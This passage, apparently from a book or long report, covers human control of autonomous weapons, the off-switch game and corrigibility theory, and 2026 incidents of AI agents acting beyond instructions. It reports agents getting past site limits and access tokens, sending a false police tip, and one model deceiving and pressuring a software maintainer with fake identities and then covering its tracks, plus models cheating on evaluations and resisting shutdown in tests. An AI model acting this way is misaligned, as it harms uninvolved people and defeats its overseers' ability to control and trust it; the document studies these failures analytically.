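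Suppose an earlier attack has set a farmhouse on fire, and a fire engine has driven in from the next town to put it out. Nobody predicted this kind of event when they emptied the valley. Tracking fails because the software responded to the fire engine's shape, much as the other program responded to snow. Whether tracing fails depends on what "in a position to understand" means. If the developers could easily have tested the software on cranes, tipper lorries and fire engines, the mistake can be traced to them or to whoever decided against the tests. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the mistake, the attack was outside meaningful human control.

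This is a sensible way to judge the attack afterwards, but it is less useful to a commander who wants to know beforehand whether she has control. Tests can show that the munition responds to the differences its testers thought of, but they cannot rule out others. The commander will not learn whether she could have foreseen a surprise until it has happened.

She may also know less about the munition than the condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can operate lawfully in that place, how quickly staff could switch it off, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Official procedures may require all this, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do it well without much better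 training.

They concluded in 2018 that a weapon that decides by itself to attack, without supervision and in an unstructured environment, would not be under meaningful human control. They left open whether future weapons could be under such control if armies used them only in suitable operations.

### Whether limits can replace a person watching

Wood argues that limits set beforehand can be enough even when nobody is watching. In his view, Article 36's demand for control over each attack effectively bans any weapon that works alone after release. It would prohibit some missile defences that armies have used for decades. It might even prohibit a shell that scatters smaller charges over several targets, since nobody controls where each charge goes.

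He distinguishes the "firing loop", in which a weapon applies its rules to a target, from the "policy loop", in which people write those rules. People need to be in the policy loop, where they can limit a weapon in several ways:

- **By its equipment.** A weapon that can fly only five miles is no danger to a city ten times as far off, and one that carries a single grenade cannot destroy a large building.
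- **By place and time.** Wood imagines a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. An army should not use it near a building site. It might use it on farmland at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out with heavy machinery.
- **By what counts as a target.** The army can require radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground to agree before the weapon attacks, or give it a list of markings it must never attack. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, it might switch that sensor off.

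Setting such limits carefully can prevent many mistakes even if no one watches the weapon. The limits work much like the staging environment in the PocketOS case and have the same weakness, because people can set limits only against dangers they have thought of.

Wood also rejects the tracking condition. He imagines a thermostat that keeps his office at 72 degrees Fahrenheit. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit and will become ill if the room is too cold. The thermostat has no information about this, so it does not respond to a moral reason that matters. But it is plainly under Wood's control, and he is at fault if he forgets to change the setting.

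Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial answer. They require only that a machine's behavior vary with reasons, not that the machine understand them, and the thermostat follows Wood's decision about the temperature. By their own reasoning about the unlawful commander, a system can be under control while it ignores important moral reasons. But this answer creates a difficulty, because the same weapon would pass the tracking test for a commander who does not care about civilians and fail it for one who does, which would give the more conscientious commander less control.

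Wood's own standard may be too easy to meet. He writes that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control criminally. By this standard, the commander had control of the munition when it hit the fire engine. But people who demand human control mostly care about what the weapon hits. Wood partly addresses this concern by requiring competence, which means that users must know a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee its effects. Whether the commander met this requirement in the fire engine case depends on what he or she could have foreseen, as it does under the tracing condition.

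The opposing view, which concerns weapons that adapt by learning, is that unpredictability can rule out control altogether. Nobody has programmed all their responses, so setting the initial rules may not be enough to control the weapons. Miller discusses this view with reference to a 2024 book by the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo.

Miller replies that control is a matter of degree. Unpredictability reduces it, and people must then decide whether the remaining control is morally acceptable. He would consider whether the weapon can learn during a mission, how large its warhead is, how far it can travel, whether civilians are nearby and what is at stake in the war. A short-range drone with a small charge over trenches that civilians left long ago poses a very different risk from a long-range missile over a town.

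The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Matthias's argument is strongest for weapons that learn in the field, but Wood excludes these weapons from his own argument, and Miller thinks that preventing them from learning during a mission may make them fairly predictable. When a weapon's software stays the same, most of the surprises come from its surroundings, and limits on where and when it operates can reduce them.

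Limits set beforehand become less reliable as time passes. A commander who sends a munition to circle over a valley for 40 minutes knows a good deal about what will be there during that time. If the munition could circle for a week, villagers who had left might come home while it was still there. Wood accepts that armies will need more precautions as a weapon travels further and takes longer to reach its target. With a long enough delay, the limits would be little better than a guess about the future, and the commander would have no way to correct it.

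Miller would prohibit weapons that people cannot override and allow some that they can. He finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override, but Sparrow had already suggested two reasons in 2007. Combat may become too fast for people to take part in each decision, and the radio links between a weapon and its operator are an obvious target for the enemy.

Neither reason shows that an army should do without an override when it could have one. A munition could keep to its limits when the enemy jams the signal and still obey an order to stop when the signal gets through. The commander in the valley could then have saved the fire crew if someone had warned her in time. The link might give the enemy a way to tamper with the weapon, but in principle designers can include both limits and an override.

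Wood makes a stronger point about people who approve each attack, distinguishing weapons that extend a person's will from systems onto which people offload it. A commander who releases the munition has to think in advance about the valley, the villagers and the weapon's defects. An analyst who receives a list of targets from an AI program may defer to it, as the Polish counsellors mostly did with their profiles. The analyst may then have made less of a decision than the commander, even though only the analyst is in the loop. This depends on how each does the job, since a commander can also release a weapon after barely considering its limits.

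### Respect for the people attacked

Some people would object to the munition even if it never made a mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the view, put forward by the Holy See among others, that it is wrong in principle to let a machine, however advanced, control whether a human being lives or dies. This objection from human dignity is about what killers owe their victims, whereas Purves and colleagues worry that a machine cannot act for the right reasons.

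Sparrow argues that if morality is to govern war at all, respect for an enemy requires at least that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill him. Otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin". A commander could answer this version of the objection by openly accepting responsibility for everyone the munition kills.

A more demanding version requires someone to have decided about each particular victim. The commander cannot satisfy this, since she does not know who will be in the valley. But artillery crews often do not know who is in a position they shell, and most people do not think this alone makes artillery immoral. Sparrow does apply a similar argument to anti-personnel mines, suggesting that they are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

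Wood would say that the objection misdescribes the weapon, because machines carry out processes and never decide anything. If a soldier sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in a certain map square, the soldier has decided on every one of those attacks. This is plausible for vehicles. The launcher's crew die because they are operating a launcher, and an enemy pilot would have attacked them for the same reason.

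This argument is less convincing when the type of target is a type of person. A munition could be programmed to search for men of a certain age carrying something long, and a farmer with a spade might fit that description. The commander would have decided that everyone who matched it should die, without anyone checking whether a particular man was a soldier. Accuracy matters to dignity here because one way to respect people is to check carefully whether they are legitimate targets.

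The objection must also be weighed against the lives of others. If the munition would kill fewer villagers than shelling the valley, refusing to use it out of respect for the launcher crews would be hard to justify to the villagers.

### The word "meaningful" and the treaty talks

Wood complains that the best-known works demanding meaningful human control often do not specify what it would look like in practice. Miller finds the word "meaningful" ambiguous. It could mean only that the control is effective, or also that a morally responsible person uses it well. A commander who acts unlawfully has control in the first sense, but perhaps not in the second.

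The 2018 theory makes the idea more precise but leaves the hardest choices open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people still have to decide whose reasons a system should follow, which reasons are relevant, and how reliably it must respond to them. Two governments could both accept tracking and tracing but disagree about the munition because only one of them would tolerate one wrongful attack in every 500. No definition could settle that disagreement, but an international rule could at least require both governments to state the rate they would accept.

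Vagueness can help diplomats agree on a phrase, but it also lets officials claim to have met a requirement when they have done very little, as Hawley saw with the US Army's "positive human control" over Patriot. The experts who discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations have since replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which is no more precise. Wood thinks they probably did so because some states had come to see the older phrase as too political.

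Their 2025 draft text makes it somewhat more specific. It would require the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them, and a responsible chain of command to operate them. The traceability requirement is close to the tracing condition. A weapon that rewrites its own rules during a mission would have trouble meeting the predictability requirement, but the munition over the valley might meet it, depending on how "adequately" is interpreted.

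The draft is not yet law. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to the legal news service Jurist, the convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The conference gave the group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

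The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most of the others want:

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Preferred voluntary, non-binding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons |
| 98 states, as counted by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots | Supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one |
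| International Committee of the Red Cross | Regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules |

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most of the participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Russia is right that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians applies whatever weapon an army uses. But a new treaty could specify how long a munition may circle and whether someone must be able to recall it, which that duty does not.

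Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that delays a prohibition on autonomous weapons aimed at people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses the older phrase, "meaningful human control." Three days before the conference ended, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to act now to preserve such control over the use of force.

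### The American rule

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, most recently revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. The directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and sets conditions for them.

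Under the directive, Wood reports, trained operators must be able to understand such a weapon readily, see what state it is in, and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. Designers must also make sure that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or requests further instructions. The directive treats limits set beforehand as a large part of human judgment, much as Wood does.

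"Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "meaningful", and exercising "judgment" is different from having "control". The commander of the munition exercised judgment when she chose the valley and the hour, whether or not she could do anything about the fire engine later. The requirement that operators can switch functions off is harder to apply to a weapon they cannot reach, unless the weapon's own timer counts as a way of switching it off.

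The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagree over whether the maker of a system may also set limits on its use. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company sought assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, although a court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

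## The off-switch game and whether a machine would let itself be stopped

Requiring every weapon to have an override, as Miller proposes, helps only if the weapon obeys it. Wiener doubted that very intelligent machines would stay obedient, writing in his 1960 article on automation that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants both intelligent help and obedience. He thought a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master instead of obeying him.

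The comparison does not explain why a machine would disobey. The philosopher had his own reasons to want freedom, but a machine, as Samuel insisted, has no will of its own. Later researchers found a reason why a machine would disobey even without one.

### Why a fixed goal is a reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose a robot's only goal is to maximize its chance of delivering a cup of coffee. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch it off on the way, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%. The robot therefore disables the switch, though it has no fear of death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to many other goals, because a machine can seldom pursue them once it is switched off.

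*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this reasoning needs more assumptions than its supporters usually defend. A machine may have several goals, including respect for what people want, which would count against disabling the switch. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on could do harm. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. He writes that the dog does not always do what he wants, but will not eat him.

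This is a good objection to the claim that any intelligent machine would resist shutdown. The coffee robot resists because its designers gave it a single goal and nothing to weigh against it. A real system could be more like the robot or the dog, depending on what it learned in training. In tests, some recent AI models have avoided shutdown to finish a task, but how often they did so varied greatly with the model and the wording of its instructions.

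### How the game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a design that would give a machine a reason to leave its switch alone. Their idea was to make the robot serve a person's interests while leaving it unsure what those interests are. They modelled this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering some act, and moves first. It has three options:

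- act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it;
- switch itself off;
- tell the human what it proposes and wait, so that she can either allow the act or switch the robot off.

Both players receive the same payoff, which is the act's value to the human if it goes ahead and zero if it does not. The human knows this value, but the robot can only estimate it.

In an invented example, a gardening robot considers cutting down an old tree. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the owner would welcome the extra light, making the act worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that she loves the tree, making it worth −8:

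| Robot's choice | She wants the tree gone (0.6) | She loves the tree (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −8 | 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her choose | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by letting her choose. It gains 3.2 compared with acting at once, which is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any set of probabilities, provided that the human is rational, meaning that she allows the act when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Letting her choose is then never worse than the robot's best alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the act could be either good or bad. The gain is the smaller of two amounts:

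gain = the smaller of (chance the act is good × average benefit) and (chance it is bad × average harm)

In the example these amounts are 6 and 3.2. If the robot is certain that she wants the tree gone, the second amount is zero. Acting and asking are then both worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

The result also depends on the owner's choice carrying information about what she wants. If lightning had a 50% chance of disabling the robot before it cut the tree, regardless of what she wanted, waiting would be worth only half of 2.8, or 1.4, and the robot would do better to act at once.

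### Human error and a confident robot

People also press switches by mistake, or fail to press them when they should. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, the robot gets the +10 only when she correctly allows the act, and suffers the −8 when she wrongly allows it:

value of letting her choose = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 8 = 6 − 9.2*e*

This falls below 2.8, the value of acting at once, when *e* exceeds about 0.35. The robot therefore puts up with a fairly careless owner, but it becomes less tolerant as it grows more confident:

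| Robot's confidence that she wants the tree gone | Value of acting | Value of asking an owner who never errs | Error rate above which it acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If an owner errs one time in twenty, the robot stops deferring to her once it is 95% sure it is right. The more the robot learns about her, the less reason it has to defer, which is close to what Wiener feared. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a robot with a fallible human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

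Sometimes the robot ought to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch. Moor's case against overriding safe cars has the same structure, with adults in place of the toddler. Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that has no idea what its owner wants cannot choose sensible actions to propose.

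Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the robot may misunderstand the owner's answer. Mishearing yes as no has the same effect in the example as a mistake by the owner, so both kinds of error add to *e*. Neth also questions whether a robot would always value the answer. The proof assumes that the robot maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly, but revising them correctly can take an impractical amount of computation. A robot designed to give extra weight to the worst case might prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Designers might well want such caution for other reasons, but they would then lose the guarantee that the robot will ask.

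Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information in their game, whereas a real robot might disable its switch, learn what the human wants in some other way, and then decide for itself.

### When the human and the robot see different things

The owner of the tree knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the others: the human is rational, she and the AI share the same payoff, asking doesn't reduce that payoff, and they play only once.

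In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
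| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Their average payoff is then 1.

The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that any code it asks about is new, so she refuses it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues thus prove that an AI with exactly the same interests as a rational human may still do best by sometimes bypassing her.

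An obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. The paper proves that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But partial remedies can make an AI defer less often. In some of the paper's examples, this happens when the human has more information, or when the AI can send her a slightly longer message.

The woman is better off on average in all these cases, so the assistant is not working against her. But she loses the chance to stop it whenever it holds old code, and she cannot tell from this behaviour alone whether it is helping her or has misjudged what she wants.

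### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot that has misjudged what people want because of a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. The robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth 2 minus 52 times an unknown number. That number is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the true value of the risky act is either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot calculates the value as 2 or 54.

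The faulty robot prefers the risky act whatever the unknown number is. It can learn only about that number from the human's orders, so no order can change its choice. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, while the most anyone can gain is 2. Adding an off switch does not help, because the robot treats an order to shut down as advice too.

Carey then makes the robot obey shutdown orders automatically. The human can now ask for the safe act and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. But if the robot can reach the risky act by a route where the switch does not work, the faulty version takes that route.

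These examples do not contradict the earlier theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human are sound. The 10% figure affects only the average harm, and a robot with a rarer fault would ignore orders just as completely when the fault occurred. Carey's objection is serious because people most need a switch when something else has gone wrong, and a switch that works only if the programmers made no relevant mistakes gives little protection against their mistakes.

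### Corrigibility

Carey's automatic switch would be safer on a robot that had no reason to avoid it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already tried to design one. They called a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. For a system with a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
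2. It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause others to.
4. Any new systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Simply rewarding the system for shutting down does not work. Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward is too low, the system will give up some other reward to keep people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the system will do the same to make them press it. It might even deliberately cause harm so that people shut it down.

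They therefore examined a method called utility indifference, which gives the system the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. They proved that such a system obeys the button and will not give up any of its normal goal to change the chance that someone presses it. But it also will not give up any of that goal to make sure that the machines it builds obey shutdown commands.

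A stranger fault appears when a chance event can determine whether the button is pressed. Suppose the system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the payment for shutting down would rise to 10. The system builds the arm because it would then get 10 whichever way the coin lands.

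Soares and colleagues concluded that no known solution met all five requirements. They also doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough. They imagined a system that maximises people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Carey gives a numerical example of the same problem.

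### Agents that accept shutdown by design

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to prefer one course of action to another only when both last equally long before shutdown. For example, an agent might prefer making ten paperclips in an hour to making five in an hour, but have no preference between being shut down after an hour and after a day, however many paperclips it could make in the day. When it has no preference, it chooses at random.

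Having no preference between an hour and a day is different from rating them as equally good, because if they were equally good, adding one paperclip to either would make it the better option. Thornley compares it to choosing an ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they like mint better with the chips.

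Thornley assumes that trainers can get an agent to follow this pattern and meet a few other simple conditions, but not that the agent's goals are good. He proves that such an agent maximises expected value while ignoring how likely each length of operation is. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment, so it has no reason to spend effort resisting. A paperclip maximiser of this kind could still do damage while running, but people could stop it.

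The design may make agents less useful. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained small agents in this way to collect coins on a grid. The agents scored almost perfectly for usefulness, but they were compared only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. In one of Thorstad's examples, pressing a button extends the game from two moves to five and lets the agent collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but one of these agents does so only some of the time, however many coins the longer game offers. People who want an agent that makes no effort to keep running may have to accept this loss of usefulness, although it would be large for work that takes months.

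Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the agent's preferences complete but divides its goal into five parts, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights differ so much that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

Assuming that designers can define and weight these parts correctly, Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the agent always waits for the human, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. This is unsurprising, because the top-priority part rewards waiting and penalises acting. A more useful result is that if the agent has learned its goals slightly wrongly, the probability of a failure stays within a limit that shrinks as the error does. This partly answers Carey, but only for small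 errors, which do not include a reversed sign.

He also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop being corrigible after an attacker has altered it. Checking whether the agent stays corrigible over a fixed period is feasible.

An agent that always waits for permission needs someone to answer each request. If it proposes hundreds of actions a day, its owner will be in much the same position as the counsellors in Poland's job centres, who could change any result but seldom did.

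### Knowing when to press the switch

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an agent can meet the requirements for accepting shutdown and still do more harm than good on average. To prove that his own design is beneficial, he relies on conditions from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). One is that the human is vigilant, meaning that she orders a shutdown whenever it seems better for her given what she knows. Another is that shutting down is safe on average.

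The original game assumes shutdown is safe by giving it a value of zero. Soares and colleagues ask what a system should do if the order to shut down arrives while it controls heavy machinery on a building site. Stopping everything immediately could endanger people nearby, but finishing safely might mean keeping parts of the system running for hours or days.

Vigilance is also hard because the owner can only act on what she knows. Suppose cutting down the tree would do harm because its roots hold up the bank behind her house, and neither she nor the robot knows this. She would like more light, so she approves. If she approves every such proposal, good or bad, letting her choose is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, the same as if the robot had no switch.

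The owner of Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem. A truthful robot can tell its owner everything it knows, but it cannot warn her about the roots if nobody has thought to check what they hold up.

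## AI agents on the open internet and acts nobody planned

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes one act and the owner gives one answer. But an AI agent working online for an afternoon may take hundreds of steps, on websites whose owners never agreed to deal with it. In 2026, several agents did things nobody had asked for, and the organisations running them published detailed accounts.

### How an agent works through a task

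A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software acts on that text. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this software the harness. Suppose a small firm asks an agent to cancel a subscription it no longer needs:

1. The model reads the goal and writes a plan, which starts with finding the supplier's account page.
2. It writes a request to use a tool, such as a web browser, in a format the harness can read. This request is known as a tool call.
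3. The harness checks that the agent has permission, carries out the request, and gives the model the result, which may be the text of a page or an error message.
4. The model reads the result and chooses the next step. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

The firm sets the goal, but the model chooses the steps. If the supplier's page requires a password the agent lacks, the model may ask the firm for it, write to the supplier, or search the firm's files. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had searched for a credential in much the same way.

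A person can enter at four points:

| When | What the person can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Set the goal, the permissions and the forbidden acts | They can forbid only what they have thought of |
| Before a step | Approve or refuse a tool call | Time and attention |
| At any moment during the task | Interrupt | They have to notice that something is wrong |
| Afterwards | Read the record and undo what they can | Some acts are permanent |

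The harness gives people an advantage that the owner of a robot that can disable its own switch lacks. The model can only request a tool call, so a harness that the agent cannot alter can refuse the request, whatever the model has written. But Zhu and Cai warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". Someone still has to notice that a step is wrong or have written a check that detects it. Zhu and Cai reviewed evidence published up to August 2026 and found better support for the claim that agents can do more things than for the claim that people can verify what agents have done.

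### Claude's acts on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of unintended act by the company's Claude models:

- running commands on a server that had a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
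- getting around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of the acts as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

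In the best-documented case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated test in which it had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips from the public, and the model filled it in and sent it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the website gave no description of a perpetrator.

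The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Their statement said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though nearly twelve weeks had passed since the model sent it. An off switch would not have helped, because the agent had finished long before anyone knew there was something to stop.

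Anthropic notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and began to change its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This limit is effective because an agent without internet access cannot write to the police. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) makes clear that the limit covers internal evaluations, so it does not prevent the same act by an agent in ordinary use.

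### Which of these acts were surprises

At least one of Claude's acts was unpredicted in kind, meaning that nobody had considered an act of that sort. Others were unpredicted only in detail, and some were breaches of limits that people had set:

| Act | What the people in charge had considered | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a harmless task on a page nobody had looked at | They wanted acts of this kind | Unpredicted in detail |
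| Inventing a witness report for the police | Apparently nothing of the sort | Unpredicted in kind |
| Submitting a form on a government site instead of stopping just before | They wanted the agent to stop | A breach of a limit |
| Working around a fee or an access token | Whoever set the restriction wanted to prevent this | A breach of a limit |

The false tip is a borderline case, but "unpredicted in kind" is the better description. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal details, buy things or send anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Someone had therefore thought about the harm an agent could do on a website, and the tip could be seen as just another form. But anyone who had thought of false witness statements would surely have forbidden them too. Other developers have now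 heard of the case, so they can no longer excuse such an act as unpredicted.

The breaches matter more for limits set in advance. The usual weakness of such limits is that people cannot foresee every danger, but in most of the cases Anthropic reported, someone had foreseen the danger and set a limit, and the agent got past it. A stronger barrier might have prevented these acts, but better foresight would not have.

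### The attack on a software project

A more serious case had come to light in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests the most capable AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. Staff ran it 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the most the models could do.

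In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

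A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. It added that several cases had come close to causing harm, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. The maintainer whose judgment stopped the attack was its target, had no role in the test, and did not know that a government body was running the agent.

AISI could have stopped the agents at any time, but for three days nobody knew there was a reason to. The unsanctioned acts began on July 25, and the test was not monitored as it ran. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed through general security monitoring that unusual data was leaving a test system, and they ended every run within an hour. The agents did not resist being shut down, and none tried to break out of its isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems.

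AISI's account of the causes makes this act hard to classify too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, but in others it behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed. Staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction. AISI says that deception of this sort had until recently been largely theoretical. Researchers had therefore considered the possibility, but the test's designers had not guarded against it. They also had some warning, because a week earlier AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its evaluations of this type, although cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger.

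### What the model did and what it said

In its reasoning during the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, the software running an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, to keep the text short enough for the model. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program made up the responses, so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise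 and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four additions, the model more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model stopped in 22 of 25 runs when given a direct order, but in none when given only the facts that made the order necessary. This is a serious weakness in an agent that works alone, because people can give orders only about acts they have foreseen. For other acts, they rely on the agent to draw the right conclusion from the facts.

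Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The finding rules out a mere lack of facts as the explanation for the attacks, but its implications for moral understanding are less clear. Hills's list of abilities includes concluding that an act is wrong when given the reason, and the model could often do this when asked. But people sometimes do what they know is wrong, and an embezzler can still understand what theft is. The experiment is better evidence that a model's answers about ethics do not reliably predict its conduct than that it cannot understand what harm is.

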